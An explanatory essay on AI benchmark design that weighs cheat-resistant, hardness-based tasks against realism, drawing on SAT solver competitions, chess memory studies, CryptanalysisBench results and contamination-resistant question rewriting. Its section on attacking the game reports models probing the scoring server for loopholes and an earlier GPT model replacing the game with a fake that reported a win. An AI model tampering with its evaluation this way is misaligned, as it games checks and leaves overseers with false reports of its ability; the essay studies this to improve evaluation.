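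The score then describes performance on the generator's problems. How well it carries over to real work depends on the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real problems, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is *δ*, a system's pass rates on the two kinds of problems differ by at most *δ*. But nobody can measure *δ* without knowing the distribution of real problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which rates the validity of agent benchmarks, describes the ideal distribution of tasks for a construct as a theoretical object that nobody can observe directly, so it has to estimate the distance from published failure rates. An evaluator might therefore know that guessing is hopeless without having a useful limit on *δ*.

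A proof also needs an exact test of success, which tasks often lack. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), benchmarks that run against live services and use a language model as the judge have no reference answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a substitute. One model writes a question and looks for errors in another model's answer, and the answer counts as correct if no criticism is upheld.

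Relying on a critic to catch errors may work well in practice, but a wrong answer passes whenever the critic misses the error. A bound on cheating would therefore require a bound on how often critics fail, which no standard cryptographic assumption provides. Evaluators can replace judgement with exact checks, such as SWE-bench's hidden tests, but those tests pass many patches that maintainers would have rejected.

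### The structure that experts use

When cryptographers find a pattern that makes a scheme's problems easier to solve, they treat it as a weakness and try to remove it. But much of an expert's skill lies in finding and using such patterns, so a problem without them, though good for cryptography, may give experts little chance to use that skill.

SAT problems show how much patterns can matter. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every SAT problem, and one exists only if P = NP. Yet solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*). *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) notes that the same kind of solver fails on most random formulas, even smaller ones.

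One of Singh and colleagues' examples comes from checking computer arithmetic. To confirm that adding two floating-point numbers gives the same result in either order, an engineer writes a formula that has a solution only if the results can differ. The solver then has to prove that no solution exists. Singh and colleagues show that this formula can be divided into a sequence of pieces, so the solver can reason about one piece at a time and carry only a short summary forward. They prove that any formula that divides this way has a proof whose length grows only polynomially with the number of variables. An idealized version of a modern solver can find that proof efficiently.

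Conclusions about random formulas may not carry over to formulas like this one. Researchers once tried to explain difficulty by the ratio of clauses to variables, because solvers take longest on random formulas near a particular ratio. According to Singh and colleagues, such measures are largely uncorrelated with the difficulty of industrial formulas.

However, a problem can have structure and still be hard. Industrial formulas tend to have variables in loosely connected clusters, and solver speed correlates with how clear the clusters are. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that formulas with clear clusters are still NP-hard as a class (as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check), and that standard solvers take exponential time on some random families of them. An evaluator could therefore build clusters into a hard problem. But it is difficult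 to know whether clusters are the feature that experts exploit, since, as Singh and colleagues conclude, no existing measure both captures the structure of real formulas and guarantees that they are easy.

Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* recounts Simon and Chase's classic finding that chess experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do after a brief look. This large advantage did not carry over to boards with the pieces rearranged at random.

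Later studies found that experts still have a smaller advantage with scrambled material. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from chess, programming, music and other fields. Expertise correlated 0.41 on average with memory for scrambled material, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. A correlation of 0.29 means that expertise accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. For programmers who saw lines of code in random order, the correlation was 0.36. This is indirect evidence about tests of problem-solving, because remembering a position isn't the same as finding a good move. But it shows that scrambled material from an expert's own field can be a weak test of expertise.

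Hen raises the same concern about planted problems. He says most of them lack the long-range structure of many real problems because they rely on random disorder or algebra. He therefore built his own instances from multiplication, which gives them real structure, but only that of arithmetic.

### What a secure test leaves out

Even if an evaluator solved all these difficulties and closed every shortcut on every task, a developer could still train a model for the tested tasks and neglect everything else.

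For example, suppose a model has two skills, *x* and *y*, and limited capacity, so that *x*² + *y*² can be at most 1. Users care about both skills equally, so the model's value to them is (*x* + *y*)/2. If the test covers only *x*, the developer does best with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which gives users a value of 0.5. With an equal split, each skill would be about 0.71, and so would the value to users. The test accurately measures *x*, but optimizing for it gives users a worse model.

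*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. An evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter announces a scoring rule, and a developer then picks the model that will score best. The paper proves that in this setting, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society.

The proof starts with any model that doesn't get the top score and adds an untested task at which that model excels. If the task matters enough, society would be better off with this model, but the developer has no reason to build it. The theorem shows that a harmful omission is possible for every such test, but the harm a particular test does depends on what it actually omits.

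The proposed remedy is to keep the choice of tasks secret. The evaluator draws one task at random from a private set and scores the model on it, so the developer has to prepare for everything that might come up. The loss to society is then at most 4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*), where *μ* is how much each task matters, *π* is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to be tested, and TV is the total variation distance between them. *B* is now the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The bound depends on what the developer believes is in the private set, so a developer who overestimates the evaluator's knowledge will train for tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

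However, a score on one task is noisy, and using more tasks reveals more about the set. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are *n* relevant tasks in total, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to *kt*/(*kt* + *n*). With 400 tasks and 8 revealed per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can counter this by continually finding and filling gaps in coverage.

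A simulation of the idea used 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator knew four. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but peaked and then fell when corrections were made. The simulated developers were mathematical models, so this checks the logic of the theory but doesn't show how companies behave.

Truong and colleagues point out that developers would specialize "even with perfect contamination controls", meaning even if no test question ever leaked into training. Hardness proofs wouldn't prevent this either, because a developer who specializes doesn't need a shortcut. They could make it worse if they exist only for certain kinds of puzzle, because an evaluator who insists on them would have fewer tasks to choose from and would leave out more of what matters.

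### Is the trade-off necessary?

All this explains why security and realism often conflict, but no published theorem seems to show that they must. Proving that would require a mathematical definition of a real skill, which nobody has.

The nearest result may be a theorem in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). It adapts a result from economics by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which workers shift their effort towards tasks that an employer can measure. In the adapted version, an AI agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. Aspect *i* has true importance *wᵢ*, and the evaluation rewards it by *rᵢ* if it is covered. If *λ* is the influence of the evaluation on the agent's behavior, the agent acts as if a covered aspect were worth *λrᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* and an uncovered one only (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ*.

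If *λ* is 0.5 and all the other numbers are 1, covered aspects count for 1 and uncovered ones for 0.5. The agent therefore puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation omits. This argument applies to every evaluation that leaves something out, whether or not it relies on computational hardness, so it gives no reason to think that provably secure tasks do worse than others of equal breadth.

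A hardness proof can also apply to a broad set of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training for a particular leaderboard as vote-rigging, where each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote. It proves that this manipulation is NP-hard under two common ways of combining many tasks into one ranking. This is weak protection in practice, because typical cases may still be easy, as they often are for SAT. But the hardness comes from combining many tasks, and none of them has to be an artificial puzzle.

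ExploitGym is stronger evidence that a task can have a hardness proof and still test real skills. Its tasks use real flaws in real software, and adding a random flag made them no less realistic. But the proof covers only guessing the flag. The conflict becomes serious when an evaluator wants the proof to cover every other way to cheat.

Some valuable skills also have exact or nearly exact success tests. ExploitGym tests whether the agent runs code with privileges it should not have. A solution to a planning problem can be checked against every constraint, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. Such tests can still miss part of the skill. ExploitGym gives no credit for an attack that reads protected memory without running code. Some of the software flaws in ExploitGym may also be impossible to exploit, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks skill.

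Finally, an artificial task can be the best way to isolate one component of a skill. Random chess positions are a poor test of chess, but they helped psychologists study expert memory in a way that real games could not. Randomizing the board destroys its large-scale patterns, so any memory advantage that experts keep must come from something else. Sala and Gobet attribute it to small familiar groups of pieces that appear by chance, and conclude that theories based only on large-scale patterns can't explain expert memory.

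A planted problem could similarly measure how well a model searches among many constraints, as long as the score isn't presented as a measure of engineering ability. An evaluator who wanted to use the score to measure engineering ability would need evidence that models that search better also engineer better. The link between expertise and memory for scrambled material suggests that such a relationship can be real but too weak to rank individual systems reliably.

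## What happens when the skill to be measured is breaking ciphers?

A puzzle about cryptographic keys is a poor test of software engineering but a much better test of whether a system can break ciphers. In most tasks, a hardness proof has to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. When the task is to break ciphers, inventing such an attack is the skill being measured, so it isn't a shortcut.

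*CryptanalysisBench*, which Lukas Fluri, Avital Shafran and colleagues released in July 2026, tests language models on cryptanalysis, or finding attacks on cryptographic schemes. The hard problem here is about as close as it ever gets to the skill being measured, but a pass can still mean several different things.

### A contest against real schemes

The benchmark has 191 tasks, each about one scheme. Most of the schemes come from four public competitions that NIST, the US standards agency, held to choose new ciphers, hash functions and digital signatures. Nobody planted weaknesses in them, and experts took years to find some of their flaws.

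Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with published attacks that are fast enough to run. Tier 2 contains the other 142. Fluri and colleagues found no practical attack on 138 of these, and the attacks on the other four are too slow for Tier 1. Models try to break Tier 2 schemes at full strength and in three weakened versions. A challenge set also includes seven well-known ciphers, among them AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and the challenge set reduces the number of rounds until there is a known attack, but one that would take too much computation to run. For AES, that means using 7 of its 10 rounds, where the best attack listed takes about 2⁹⁹ steps.

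The agent works in one container, an isolated software environment, with the scheme's source code and documentation. A second container holds the keys and plays the challenger in a security game. The agent can send it only the requests that the game allows, such as encrypting a chosen message. Depending on the scheme, the agent might win by recovering the key, forging a message, finding two inputs with the same hash, or identifying which of two messages the challenger encrypted. The agent has two hours to write an attack program. The scorer then runs that program against freshly generated secrets for up to two more hours, so copying a key during the exploration doesn't help.

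The scorer can check a recovered key or a forgery directly. When the agent has to pick between two messages, a single win could be luck, so the scorer plays 20 rounds and requires 17 wins. Someone guessing blindly wins at least 17 with probability

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.1%. This threshold also rejects some real attacks. By the textbook definition, a program that picks the right message 70% of the time has broken the scheme completely, but it would pass this test only about 11% of the time. Playing more rounds would let the scorer accept weaker attacks without accepting luck, at a higher computing cost.

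### The scores, and what separated the models

Each model attempted every task twice, and one success was enough.

| Share of schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (49 schemes) | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
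| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The full-strength scores correspond to 6 to 12 schemes. They fit a total of 135 schemes rather than 142, probably because Fluri and colleagues left out the seven challenge ciphers. Three of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and provided access to Mythos 5. Safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the evaluation, so neither model has a score.

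Models that failed on Tier 1 had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time turning it into a working program. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 schemes, up from 42. One of the additions was SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours. Mythos 5 broke it after 8.9 hours, using an attack published in 2023.

In another test, three models received a document describing the published attack along with the code. Opus 4.8 went from breaking 36 schemes to breaking 45, mostly because it found an easier way to win in the document. Sonnet 5 broke only three more and Mythos 5 only two more. On nearly half the schemes they broke in this test, the models never opened the document.

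Tier 1 therefore ranks models largely by how quickly they can program an attack they have already identified. This is part of cryptanalysis, since an attack must be implemented before it can recover keys. But the ranking may be a poor guide to which model is most likely to discover a new weakness.

### Remembered or rediscovered?

Every Tier 1 scheme has a published attack, so a model might pass by remembering it. Fresh keys don't prevent this, because the model can apply the method it remembers to a new key. For some purposes this wouldn't be a shortcut, since human cryptanalysts are supposed to know the literature, but it would be if the evaluator wanted to predict attacks on new schemes.

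Some models clearly remembered known attacks. When shown FEAL-4, an old cipher, the Claude models named the classic attack before reading far into the code. Opus 4.8 rebuilt a specialized attack from 2019 in about 100 minutes. The models had instructions not to rely on remembered solutions. On one scheme, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed and added, "But I must work from first principles." These instructions may have made recall harder to detect.

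AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, serves as a control. Alex Biryukov and colleagues published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026, and every training cutoff that the models' developers have disclosed is January 2026 or earlier. The attack works when someone uses the same secret with many different initialization vectors (IVs), which are public values that vary the computation. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task gets harder with fewer IVs. The published attack takes about an hour with 15 IVs and about 33 hours with 11.

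Fluri and colleagues gave six models budgets of about 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11 IVs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 won with 256. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 won with both 150 and 25. No model won with 15 or 11. The winners collected enough simple equations to solve for the secret, and no model at any budget used the main method of the published attack. The models that won with 25 IVs also combined the equations in pairs, which the published attack doesn't do. This reduces the number of IVs needed to about 24.

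This is good evidence that models can work out at least an elementary attack for themselves, but weaker evidence about which models do it best. A solver with 256 IVs can ignore all but 25 of them, yet both models that won with 25 lost with 256, so luck in individual runs must have mattered. We also can't tell from one scheme how many of the other Tier 1 wins came from memory, and the paper calls the control suggestive, not decisive.

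### Fourteen broken schemes, two broken designs

Tier 2 matters most for predicting new attacks, because it has few practical attacks to remember. Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful attempts and sorted the wins into four groups:

- a flaw in the scheme's design
- a gap in the specification, so that a programmer can follow it faithfully and still write insecure code
- a bug in the reference code, the sample program that designers submit, which contradicts a clear specification
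- a fault introduced by weakening the scheme, which can't occur at full strength.

Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Only two of these had flawed designs, while two had gaps in their specifications and ten had bugs in their reference code.

SpoC, one of the two flawed designs, encrypts a message and protects it against tampering. It loads the key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a public, reversible operation. If there is nothing to encrypt or authenticate, the 128-bit version skips the first scramble. An attacker who requests one empty message and one single-block message can learn the whole state as it is after one scramble, reverse that scramble, and read the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same two requests. Earlier public attacks worked only on weakened versions of SpoC or needed large amounts of data against a smaller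 variant.

The other flawed design was KINDI, a scheme for sending someone a secret key. Similar schemes usually check an incoming ciphertext by decrypting it, encrypting the result again and comparing that with the original. KINDI's designers left this check out to save time, since they had a proof that only one ciphertext could produce any given key. The proof was wrong, because slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key. Mythos 5 recovered the secret by observing which alterations changed the key. A security proof can therefore fail because of a mistake in the proof itself, even if its definition, its model of the attacker and its assumption are all sound.

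LIMA has a specification gap. It doesn't require programmers to reject unusual ways of writing the same number, so an attacker can rewrite a forbidden ciphertext to look different but decrypt to the same message. All five models found this. The attacks on EMBLEM and Twister exploited bugs in the code and would have failed against correct code. In EMBLEM, a routine returned a value it had never set, which filled part of the public key with zeros. In Twister, a pointer error made the hash function skip blocks of the message.

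Counting only design flaws changes the ranking. Mythos 5 has two, Sonnet 5 has one, and the other three models have none, including GPT-5.5, which came second at full strength. The scorer can't distinguish design flaws from programming errors, because it records the same pass for SpoC as for Twister. Winning the game proves that the agent broke the program it received, but someone has to study the attempt to learn whether it used cryptanalysis or found a programming error. The paper doesn't specify whether people or models studied the attempts.

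### Weakened ciphers

When human cryptanalysts can't break a scheme, they commonly study weakened versions of it, hoping to learn about the original. But difficulty can change abruptly from one version to the next. The best known attack on AES takes about 2¹⁶ steps at 5 rounds, 2⁴⁰ at 6 and 2⁹⁹ at 7. A good computer can run the 6-round attack, but no computer will ever run the 7-round one, and there is no version in between.

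Most schemes have no standard weakened version, so Fluri and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose smaller parameters for them. Breaking the resulting variants would take 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ operations (easy), 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰ (medium) or 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰ (hard). These variants did separate the models. At the easy level, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes by genuine cryptanalysis, compared with 13 to 21 for the others. At the hard level, it broke about eight, and the other models broke about one each.

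In the raw scores for the hard level, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each passed on 8.5% of the schemes, or about 12, so roughly 11 of those passes came from something other than cryptanalysis.

The agent's eight processor cores can run roughly 2⁴⁷ cycles in two hours, so an attack that needed 2⁶⁰ operations could not finish in that time. A win at the hard level therefore means either that the model found a better attack than the variant's designers expected or that the variant was weaker than they intended, and again we can't tell which from the pass alone.

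In some cases, the weakening process introduced the fault. One variant of Twister stopped reading its input too early, so the last part of a message had no effect on the hash, and anyone could change that part to get a collision. In Mersenne-756839, one parameter shrank but a buffer that depended on it stayed the same size. Each model got eight or nine wins from such faults, mostly at the easy level. These wins make up a larger share of a weak model's total, so they make the models look more alike than they are.

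### Attacking the game instead of the cipher

When the scheme was at full strength, the models usually concluded that it was secure. Most of them then spent the remaining time looking for faults in the game server. They varied the capitalization of parameter names, searched for undocumented commands, and re-encoded the one ciphertext that the rules forbade them to decrypt, so that the server might not recognize it. GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of scripted sessions for each probe. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, checked it against the server, tried a real attack, and reported that it had failed.

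These efforts failed, but one had succeeded against an earlier version of the benchmark. A GPT model took control of the game and replaced it with a fake that reported a win, which the scorer accepted. The flaw was in the software that enforced the game's rules, not in the rules themselves.

The instructions may have encouraged this behavior. On every task, they included an assurance that an efficient break was possible, which is probably false for most full-strength schemes. Given that assurance, a model that finds no weakness in the cipher has a reason to look outside it. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.8 received the same instructions.

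A legitimate attack on LIMA might look almost identical to tampering. Rewriting the forbidden ciphertext is legitimate because it exploits a gap in LIMA's specification, but the same action would be tampering if it exploited a carelessly written server. The evaluator would have to find out which piece of software was at fault.

### Does every working attack count?

Fluri and colleagues argue that the form of a solution doesn't matter here, though it might in mathematics, because "any working attack on a real primitive has direct consequences". A primitive is a basic building block such as a cipher or a hash function. They kept the buggy reference code because other cryptographers had reviewed that version, and because correcting and rechecking so many schemes would be impractical.

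This is a good argument for code that people use, because someone whose messages leak doesn't care whether the designer or the programmer made the mistake. But most of the schemes that were broken at full strength were early competition entries that NIST never adopted, and fixing a bug in their sample code would leave the design intact.

Finding such bugs can also take little cryptanalysis. Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia (2024) describe how, in 2018, Nicky Mouha and colleagues tested programs submitted to NIST's competition for a new hash function. They found previously unknown bugs in a significant portion of the programs, including two of the five finalists, by searching for inputs that violated properties every hash function should have. They did this without studying how the programs worked.

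Wins against flawed code are therefore good evidence that a model can defeat cryptographic software, but poor evidence that it can find flaws in cryptographic designs. An evaluator could automatically distinguish attacks on the code from attacks on the design by running each attack against a second, independently written program for the same cipher, since an attack on the design should defeat both. Someone would have to write these extra programs, though, and the programs might have bugs too.

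The argument doesn't work for weakened variants, because nobody uses them. The paper accepts that they may have little cryptographic interest but defends them as hard problems that can still measure a model's ability. That seems right when the model uses a genuine cryptanalytic technique, but a win that exploits an error in the weakening process has no consequences and measures little beyond attention to the code.

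Evaluators can avoid some of this ambiguity by using deliberately planted weaknesses. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 150 challenges from hacking competitions. In one, a program encrypts the same message twice with RSA, using the same modulus *N* but different exponents, 71 and 101. Since 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1, an attacker can recover the message without factoring *N* by raising the first ciphertext to the power 37 and dividing it by the second raised to the power 26, all modulo *N*.

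A pass is easier to interpret here because the evaluator knows which weakness the solver should have used. Experts spent an estimated 300 hours choosing and checking the challenges and preparing solutions, partly to make sure that each one tested a cryptographic weakness and not a simple trick. But the skill is narrower because the solver knows that someone put a flaw there to be found, which nobody could have promised about SpoC. Competition challenges also tend to have published solutions, so *AICrypto* takes 137 of its 150 challenges from 2023 or later.

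The best models in that study scored well below human experts on the challenges but above them on multiple-choice questions. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may not hold for current ones.

### Attacks that nobody can run

An exact test of success also leaves out a large part of cryptanalysis. Researchers often publish attacks that require too many resources to carry out, because these attacks show how much safety margin a cipher has left. The benchmark can't score them.

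Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published with the benchmark, describes attacks of both kinds. Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering, which reduced the estimated work needed to break its smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The model also made an existing type of attack on 7-round AES between 200 and 800 times faster. That attack builds on earlier work that requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. It would earn no credit in the benchmark, even though 7-round AES is one of the challenge ciphers.

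The AES attack was harder to check than the HAWK attack. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so the researchers could test it directly. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker.

Cryptographers have so far treated these results as real but limited. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, calls them early but worth watching. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, considers the HAWK attack a meaningful break of the scheme's claimed security. He sees no threat to AES and suggests the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

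A later paper, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026), followed a similar pattern. Agents searched for attacks and returned each candidate with an exact example that anyone could reproduce. A researcher then decided whether the example showed a break, a defect or only a gap in what the scheme covered. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. Each failure was in what the designers had built on top of a hard problem, not in the problem itself. The same was true of SpoC, whose scrambling operation held up. These results are somewhat reassuring for evaluators who depend on a standard hash, but less so for those who design their own scheme around one.

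In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find a faster theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two of NIST's newest standards. According to *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* (南, 2026), 21 cryptographers reviewed the attack and concluded that it does not break the standards. The attack would need an enormous quantum computer, so no evaluator could have checked whether it breaks the standards by running it in a security game.

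## Has the trade-off been measured?

The argument that making tasks harder to cheat on makes them less like real work is mainly theoretical. A direct test would need tasks that vary in how hard they are to cheat on and an independent measure of the skill they are meant to test. No published study appears to do this for tasks with hardness proofs, but several measure something related, and the closest is about leaked answers.

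### Rewriting leaked questions

When a benchmark's questions leak into training data, its owners can write new ones, but this is expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 questions by subject experts, cost more than $120,000. A cheaper option is to rewrite the old questions so that remembering the answers no longer helps. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 ways of doing this on 10 language models and five benchmarks.

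A good rewrite keeps the question testing the same thing but removes any advantage from having seen the original. Sun and colleagues measure these properties as fidelity and contamination resistance. Suppose a "clean" model *M* has never seen a benchmark *D*, and *M*ᴰ is the same model after training on *D*. A rewriting strategy *S* turns *D* into *D*ˢ. *R*(*M*, *D*) lists the model's results on the benchmark, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and *H* is the fraction of questions on which two such lists differ. Then

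Fidelity(*S*) = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*ˢ))

Resistance(*S*) = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*ˢ), *R*(*M*ᴰ, *D*ˢ)).

Here is an invented example with five questions and two strategies. The first is to swap in synonyms, and the second is to write new questions on the same topics.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, clean model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synonyms, clean model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
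| Synonyms, contaminated model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New questions, clean model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New questions, contaminated model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Synonyms leave the clean model's results unchanged, so fidelity is 1. But training on the original questions changes two of the five results, so resistance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With the new questions, training on the originals changes nothing, so resistance is 1. But the clean model's results change on four of the five questions, so fidelity is 0.2. A researcher who looked only at total scores would think the new questions worked perfectly, because the contaminated model scores 40% on them and the clean model scored 40% on the originals.

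Sun and colleagues needed models that had not already seen the benchmarks, so they screened 14 with three detection methods and kept the 10 that passed all three. They then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. The mild version, meant to imitate an accidental leak, made one pass through the questions mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples. The intensive version, meant to imitate deliberate cheating, made three passes through the benchmark alone.

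These are some of the results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, averaged over the 10 models:

| Rewriting strategy | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Adding typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Combining six kinds of edit | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Writing new questions that test basic recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

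Small edits kept fidelity high but barely improved resistance, and the larger changes that did improve it lowered fidelity. Sixteen of the 20 strategies try to preserve a question's meaning, and none of these made questions significantly more resistant than the unchanged ones on all five benchmarks. The other four use a language model to write new questions. They significantly improved resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but had low fidelity. For example, one original question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The new version asked how this reaction compares with other acid–base reactions, which is much harder.

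A fidelity of 0.655 is also worse than it looks. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in each version, and how it does on one version is unrelated to how it does on the other, its results will still match on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the questions.

The trade-off didn't appear on every benchmark. On RepliQA, a benchmark about fictional entities, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance after intensive training from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the same translation reduced fidelity to 0.742 and left resistance at about 0.75. The high fidelity on RepliQA may not mean much, because every strategy scored above 0.95 there. Scores could be that high if clean models got nearly the same questions wrong regardless of the wording.

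This is the best direct evidence that making a test harder to cheat on can change what it measures, but it covers only one kind of shortcut, remembering answers. The models were small (3 to 34 billion parameters), and the contamination came from extra training on the benchmark at the end, not from a leak into a huge original training set. None of the strategies relied on a computational assumption. A task with a fresh random key doesn't have this problem, because there is no old answer to remember.

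Fidelity also differs from construct validity because it measures agreement with the original benchmark, which the study assumes is good. If the original was a poor test of the skill, a rewrite that fixed it would lose fidelity. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean poor quality, and treat low fidelity as a reason to check the new questions by hand.

### Random and industrial formulas

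SAT solver competitions provide a much longer record of how well artificial problems predict performance on real ones. They began in 2002 and have often used both kinds. The 2012 event had separate tracks for formulas from real applications, hard combinatorial puzzles and randomly generated formulas (Balint, Belov and colleagues, *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition*).

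Two kinds of solver dominate these tracks. A clause-learning solver assigns a value to a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, then backs up and continues. A local-search solver instead changes the values of a few variables at a time.

*Integrating Conflict Driven Clause Learning to Local Search* (2009) compared solvers from both families. MiniSat, a clause-learning solver, did best on industrial and puzzle formulas, but local search generally did better on random formulas that had a solution. *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need* (2019) described the same division in the SAT competitions. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) calls it well known that solvers that are good at industrial formulas are bad at random ones, and vice versa. Balint and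 colleagues report that a third kind of solver, March, had repeatedly dominated the category for random formulas without a solution. March looks ahead at the consequences of a choice before making it.

Solver developers act as if the categories test different things. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (2015) reports that in a 2014 contest where developers chose their tracks, some entered only random ones, while the developers of a solver called Riss entered every track except the one for random formulas with solutions. *SATzilla2012 Solver Description* (2012) says that SATzilla, a program that chooses among many solvers, had separate settings for application, puzzle and random formulas.

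A good score on random formulas may also require few of the techniques that industrial problems need. *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need* tested a simple method that mostly follows forced choices, which arise when all but one of the conditions in a clause have failed and the last must hold. The method regularly restarts from scratch. A basic prototype would have come second in the random tracks of both 2017 and 2018, ahead of much more sophisticated solvers.

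Planted problems make this division less clear. The random track in 2018 included formulas with planted solutions and attracted 10 solvers, compared with 41 in the Main Track (Heule, Järvisalo and Suda, *SAT Competition 2018*, 2019). The winner, Sparrow2Riss, combines a local-search solver with Riss, which learns clauses. *On the Effect of Learned Clauses on Stochastic Local Search* (2020) reports results for a local-search solver run on the same 255 formulas after a clause-learning stage that typically took about eight seconds. This solver beat Sparrow2Riss and was the fastest or tied for fastest on all three types of formula in the track. Techniques used on industrial problems can therefore help with artificial ones, even if the best overall solvers differ.

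We can't use these competitions to measure how strongly performance on the two kinds of formula correlates, because developers enter the tracks they expect to do well in, so many solvers have results for only one kind. The Main Track is also an imperfect sample of industrial work. In 2018, its 400 formulas included 20 from codebreaking, 17 related to Bitcoin and 10 from factoring. Heule and colleagues wanted the set to represent how SAT solvers are used in practice, but they say this is hard to achieve and that a different selection could easily change the winners.

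Differences in the formulas' structure help explain why the results differ. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* measured modularity, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when variables connect mostly within clusters. Many industrial formulas scored above 0.8, while random formulas had no clear clusters. Industrial formulas also tend to be "scale-free", meaning a few variables appear in very many clauses.

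*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* showed that some artificial formulas with these clusters remain very hard for standard solvers, so imitating the clusters may still leave out what makes industrial formulas easier to solve. Size doesn't predict difficulty either. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes that puzzle formulas are often much smaller than industrial ones but very hard for clause-learning solvers.

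The competition organizers also faced something like the trade-off between fidelity and resistance. Developers had been tuning their solvers to formulas from earlier years, so a solver might quickly reach a solution by luck. Shuffling the old formulas would have made this harder but also destroyed the order of the clauses, which can contain useful structure. Heule and colleagues instead used only new formulas in 2018. They required each Main Track team to submit 20 and used at most 20 from any outside contributor. The new formulas made tuning harder while keeping the clause order intact, but many people had to do extra work to supply them.

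All this shows that performance on artificial problems can be a poor guide to performance on real ones, even when both have the same format. The effect may be smaller for language models, because a typical SAT solver relies on a fixed set of techniques, while a language model can use a method that suits the problem, or run an existing solver if it has a computer. Whether a language model's puzzle scores predict its practical work therefore has to be tested separately.

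### Do puzzle scores predict practical work?

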